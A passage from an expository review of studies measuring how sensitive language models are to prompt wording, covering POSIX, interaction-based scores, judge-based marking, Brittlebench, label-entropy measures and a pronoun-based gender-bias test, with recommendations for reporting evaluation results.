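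Qin and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about fine-tuning. They tested 50 open models, mostly with small template changes such as "ANSWER::" for "Answer:". In the scores they list for ARC, the instruct model was less sensitive than its base model in 14 of 15 pairs. One of these was a version of Mistral 7B, which was the exception on MMLU templates in *POSIX*.

Their measure works quite differently from POSIX. It starts from the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. They hide every possible combination of the words in the question and the options, and record the log-odds each time. From these they calculate interactions, which are effects that depend on a set of words together. For two words, the simplest kind of interaction is

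I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

where v is the log-odds with only those words visible. In the phrase "green hand", an old idiom for a beginner, the two words together have an effect that neither has alone.

Qin and colleagues rescale the interactions, keep those above a threshold, and compare each one between two templates. They divide the absolute difference between the two values by the average of their absolute values, then average over all interactions to get a result between 0 and 2. In their example of a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61 and would contribute about 0.02. Another, involving "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", went from 0.52 to −0.06 and would contribute the maximum of 2, as any change of sign does.

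If a model is choosing between two answers, halving its temperature doubles all its log-odds and therefore all its interactions. Rescaling removes this factor, so the rescaled score stays the same, whereas the POSIX score, ψ, can double. The rescaled score is therefore much less affected by the extra confidence that instruction tuning tends to bring.

This could account for the sharpest disagreement between the two studies. Qin and colleagues also tested paraphrases of open-ended requests, mainly with Llama 2, and again found the fine-tuned models less sensitive, while the POSIX score of Llama 2 7B more than doubled after fine-tuning. These results could both be true of the same model, because fine-tuning may make it combine the words of a request more consistently but also favor more strongly whichever opening for its response the wording suggests. Neither study tested this explanation,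 and they also used different requests.

### Model size

*POSIX* compares model sizes using OLMo at 1 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion. With the Mixture on MMLU, the score rose with size for OLMo, from 0.60 to 1.13, and fell for the Llama 2 base model, from 0.82 to 0.68. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that a higher parameter count does not necessarily reduce sensitivity. The OLMo result is enough to support that conclusion, but two sizes in each of two families are too few to show whether there is a general trend.

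The Llama 2 results suggest that larger models are less sensitive to prompt wording. The 13B model scored lower in 14 of 16 comparisons, though often by little, across base and chat models and all four types of variation on MMLU and Alpaca. Both exceptions were template changes on MMLU. The evidence against a benefit from size therefore comes mostly from OLMo, where the smaller model may have scored low because it was close to guessing. A model that is close to guessing gives the options similar probabilities whatever the wording, which keeps the ratios near 1. On BBH, the two OLMo models scored almost the same (1.02 and 1.03).

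Zhuo and colleagues state that larger models are more robust, but their zero-shot results are mixed. Llama 3 70B Instruct had the lowest average PromptSensiScore of the eight models they tested on four datasets. Two small models, InternLM2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, had the next lowest scores, and three Qwen1.5 models of very different sizes scored about the same as one another. Like older measures based on accuracy, PromptSensiScore treats all wrong answers alike, and a model that is right almost every time must score close to zero. Some of Llama 3 70B's advantage may come from answering more questions correctly.

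Qin and colleagues have stronger evidence, since they compared up to seven sizes within a family. In the Qwen2.5 series, their score fell with each increase in size, from 1.68 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.27 at 72 billion. For the Llama 2 base models, it fell from 1.72 at 7 billion to 1.63 at 13 billion and 1.51 at 70 billion. The OLMo 2 models didn't follow this trend, scoring about 1.63 at 7, 13 and 32 billion.

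The difference in measures explains less here than it does for instruction tuning, because the two studies' results mostly agree in direction where they tested the same base models. Qin and colleagues' score also rises from OLMo 1B to OLMo 7B (1.63 to 1.70), but they left that series out of their comparison of sizes. The range of models tested probably matters more. About 70% of the fall in the Qwen2.5 series came above 7 billion parameters, where the 2024 experiments tested only the 13B versions of Llama 2.

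## What prompt sensitivity means for the reliability of evaluations

Rewording a prompt can change the probability of a model's response, whether its answer is correct, and how the model ranks against others. POSIX measures only the change in probability. People who read benchmark results usually care more about correctness and rank, and neither has to change when the probability does.

If a rewording lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, ψ is above zero, but a test scored only on the most probable answer still marks the model correct. A new template could also lower one model's accuracy from 80% to 75% and another's from 70% to 68%. Some answers would change from right to wrong, but the models' ranking would stay the same.

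A small change in probability can also matter more than a large one. If the probabilities of "B" and "C" are 0.51 and 0.49 with one wording, and 0.49 and 0.51 with another, the model's preferred answer changes even though ψ is only 0.04.

### Errors in marking

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from how researchers marked the answers. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each.

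A common way to mark multiple-choice questions is to count the most probable option as the model's answer. This can go wrong when the template specifies a particular form of reply. One of the 12 templates requires the model to write "I have chosen option" and then its choice. A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probabilities of the option letters at that point may be a poor guide to its choice. Hua and colleagues compared this method with a language-model judge, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the two answers matched.

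Accuracy varied much less between templates with the judge. With the conventional method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, the same as guessing, to 90%. The standard deviation across templates was 0.28, and the judge reduced it to 0.005, or half a percentage point. The rankings of the four open models also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the same order. With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

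| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the order of the models still changed a good deal. The correlation was 0.90 with the three commercial models included, probably because they were so far ahead of the open models that the two groups rarely changed places.

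Not every evaluation needs a judge. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that checks whether two expressions are equivalent gave rankings as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both). Older models can also benefit from a judge. For Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the models in the POSIX experiments, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02.

A model used as a judge can itself be sensitive to prompt wording. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) cites evidence that small changes to an evaluation prompt can substantially alter a judge's decisions, and *JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark for this problem. The risk is smaller when the judge only has to compare a response with a known answer, and Hua and colleagues found close agreement between their judge and three students. But the choice of judge still mattered for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash,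 whose standard deviation on ARC-Challenge was 0.020 when it judged its own responses and 0.005 when GPT-4o mini judged them.

The students' marks also show that results on individual questions can change with the template even when average accuracy barely does. They marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, some templates led to correct answers and others to wrong ones. On ARC-Challenge, results changed for 14% of Gemma 2's sampled questions, even though its overall accuracy hardly moved, so gains and losses must have largely cancelled out. On GPQA Diamond, results changed for 48%. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is a fair description of average accuracy on most of their benchmarks but too strong for individual questions.

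Hua and colleagues wrongly name the 2024 POSIX study as an example of work that relies on rigid marking. POSIX doesn't mark answers, so it has no marking for a judge to correct. It has a related weakness, though, because it treats different phrasings of the same answer as different responses. A template that asks for "I have chosen option B" could therefore raise ψ without changing the answer. The templates in the POSIX experiments don't prescribe such formats, but open-ended requests leave plenty of room for synonyms.

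*POSIX* defends counting a change in likelihood as sensitivity even when the responses are identical. This is convincing for a model that samples its answers at random. If an answer's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the share of other answers would rise from 10% to 40%, and users would notice. The same fall would not have affected the results of Hua and colleagues, who had the models always take the most probable token. The defence is weaker for synonyms, because a difference that doesn't matter can then produce a high score.

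### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues reach a less reassuring conclusion in the October 2026 version of Brittlebench. They changed benchmark questions in 15 ways, which fall into four groups. The first group damaged words or spacing, and the second padded each end of the prompt with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks. The third added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and the fourth consisted of paraphrases. The table gives the accuracy lost to the most harmful change in each group, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks with zero-shot prompts.

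| Model | Original accuracy | Words and spacing | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Some of the changes to the prompts were severe. Claude Opus 4.5 lost its 6.5 points when the researchers gave each character a 10% chance of being followed by up to ten added spaces. Few real prompts look like that. Its score fell by 4.3 points when each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo.

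The largest loss in the table, the basis for the headline figure of about 21%, came from putting quotation marks around the prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The model's accuracy fell to 21.9%, and to 10.7%, well below chance, when the prompts also contained few-shot examples. Romanou and colleagues accepted only a letter inside a special answer tag, so many responses probably contained no readable answer. If so, much of this loss comes from the kind of marking error that Hua and colleagues describe.

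Marking errors can't explain all the losses, though. On HumanEval, a test of code writing, damage to words and spacing reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models often copied the damage into their code, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which doesn't run.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in correctness comes from the questions and how much from the prompts. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

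Var(Y) = Var(average Y of each question) + average of Var(Y within each question)

The first term reflects the difficulty of the questions, and the second reflects the effect of changing the prompt. Suppose a test has two questions, each in four versions. A model answers every version of one question correctly, but only two versions of the other. Its average scores are 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variances within the questions are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. The total is 0.1875, and two thirds of it comes from the prompts. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score.

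The share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers ran each prompt only once, so random differences between runs count as effects of the prompt. A model can also have a high share and still perform very reliably. If it answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in all ten versions and the other ten in nine versions, its accuracy is 99% but its brittleness score is 0.91. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy.

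A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure also needs caution, because one swap between two closely matched models counts as a change, and without repeated runs it is unclear how often the order would have changed by chance. In zero-shot prompts, the average rank correlation with the original order ranged from 0.63 for added line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. It was higher for most changes in few-shot prompts. This comparison did not include the two commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher average accuracy than GPT-5 with all 15 changes, although most of the changes lowered both models' scores.

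The designs of the two studies explain much of their disagreement. Hua and colleagues left the questions intact, used a judge that could recognise differently phrased answers, and reported the typical variation between templates. Romanou and colleagues often damaged the questions, accepted answers only in a fixed format, and reported the worst change in each group. The two studies' results are closer for paraphrases, which lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy very little and didn't lower the average accuracy of the Llama 3.1 models. GPT-5 is the exception, but its loss of 5.7 points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.4. For most of these models, average accuracy seems to fall much less when questions are cleanly reworded than when their text is damaged.

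### Models that hide their probabilities

Romanou and colleagues based their scores on correctness partly because token probabilities aren't available for some models. This is a bigger obstacle for POSIX, which needs the probability of a response after a different prompt from the one that produced it. Evaluators can calculate this probability for an open model, but a commercial interface may return probabilities only for the text the model has just written, or none at all.

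Both restrictions appear in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them from those two models with reasoning switched off, but only for text the models generate. That can be enough for a one-letter answer if the interface also lists the most probable alternatives, because the list will usually include the other options. It isn't enough for a 30-token response, because the alternatives at each position depend on the text the model has already written.

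Reasoning models pose a further difficulty, because they write a long reasoning text before they answer. The probability of answer a after prompt x is

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text r. There are far too many to list. Using a single reasoning text doesn't solve the problem, because by the end of it the model has usually settled on an answer, whose probability is then close to 1 whatever the original wording. Scoring the reasoning and the answer together as one response is no better, because dividing by the length of a long reasoning text would make a change in a one-token answer almost invisible.

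An evaluator can instead run the model many times on each prompt and count its answers. If the model answers "B" in 90 of 100 runs with one prompt and in 60 of 100 with another, the estimated log ratio is ln 1.5, or 0.41. This method requires many runs, and it fails when an answer never appears with one of the prompts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Prompt sensitivity still needs to be measured even if a model reasons before answering. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, its average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

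Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, also use only sampled answers. They draw several answers to each of several paraphrases of a prompt and turn each answer into an embedding. They split the variance of the embeddings into a part between paraphrases and a part within them. The share between paraphrases measures how much of the model's uncertainty comes from wording. This avoids two problems described above, since synonymous answers add little to the variance and random differences between runs are measured separately. With only a few answers per paraphrase, however, chance differences can still inflate the share attributed to wording.

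For tasks with a fixed set of labels, there is a simpler option. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define sensitivity as the entropy of a model's predicted labels across rewordings, divided by its maximum:

S = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c) / ln C

Here C is the number of classes and p(c) is the share of rewordings for which the model predicts class c. S is 0 if the predicted class never changes and 1 if the predictions are spread evenly over all classes. Calculating S doesn't require token probabilities or correct answers.

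Their second measure, consistency, does require the true classes. It compares two items that belong to the same class:

consistency = 1 − ½ · Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

where p and q are the items' label shares. If one item gets the label "Number" with every rewording and the other gets "Number" half the time and "Description" the other half, their consistency is 0.5. Low consistency means that the same rewordings affect similar items differently, so a better prompt may not be enough to solve the problem.

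Errica and colleagues show how sensitivity can reveal a flaw in the instructions. They asked Llama 3 70B Instruct to sort questions into six classes, using 30 versions of the instructions. The ten most sensitive questions all concerned dates. One asked when the Hindenburg crashed, and the model classified it correctly with only 17 of the 30 versions. After the researchers added a sentence saying that questions about dates belong to the class "Number", the model classified that question correctly 29 times, and the question's sensitivity fell from 0.67 to 0.08. Part of the model's apparent instability had come from the original instructions, which didn't make clear where dates belonged.

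Unlike POSIX, this measure misses changes in confidence that leave the label the same, and it doesn't work for free text. It does work for reasoning models, but an evaluator should repeat some prompts unchanged to see how often the label changes by chance.

### A test of gender bias

Some evaluations have no correct answers, and their results are the model's probabilities. Gao and Kreiss studied one such case, in which researchers infer gender bias from the probabilities a model assigns to pronouns. In one of their tasks, researchers give a model a sentence about a person with a certain physical attribute, such as long hair, and compare the probabilities that the next sentence begins with "he", "she" or "they".

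The prompts varied in whether they mentioned gender and whether they contained an explicit instruction. The difference between two versions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the pronouns' shares, which ranges from 0 to 1. The average was around 0.5 for most of the six open models tested. The models consistently favoured "they" more and "he" less when the prompts looked more like a test of gender bias.

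Asking for the "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind is a different request from asking for the word that comes to mind, so this part of the result isn't pure prompt sensitivity as POSIX defines it. It is still a serious problem for safety evaluations, because a developer could make a model look fairer by choosing a prompt that is obviously a test, without changing how the model behaves in ordinary use.

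The shifts were larger when the researchers counted the pronouns the models chose than when they compared probabilities, because a small change in probability can change the choice. Gao and Kreiss recommend using a diverse set of prompts and reporting the range of results.

### What to report

An evaluator should test several prompts and publish them with the scoring method. Twelve templates may be enough for a stable average, since Hua and colleagues got similar results on ARC-Challenge with 12 templates and with more than 100. The choice of prompts matters at least as much as their number. Clean templates show little about how typos affect a model's responses. Evaluators also should not treat results from heavily damaged text as a measure of performance in everyday use.

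Evaluators should report the average score with its spread across prompts and the share of items whose result changed between prompts. For example, they might report that a model's accuracy averaged 82% over 12 templates and ranged from 80% to 84%, and that the model answered 20% of the questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. If repeating one template 12 times changes the result for 15% of the questions, most of that 20% may be due to chance. When comparing two models, it also helps to state how many templates each model scored higher with.

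These figures still don't measure changes in the model's confidence. For open models, evaluators can add POSIX or another measure based on likelihood. They should also report the length of the responses and how the model chose its tokens, because both affect the score. For models whose probabilities aren't available, evaluators can report how often each answer appears in repeated runs.
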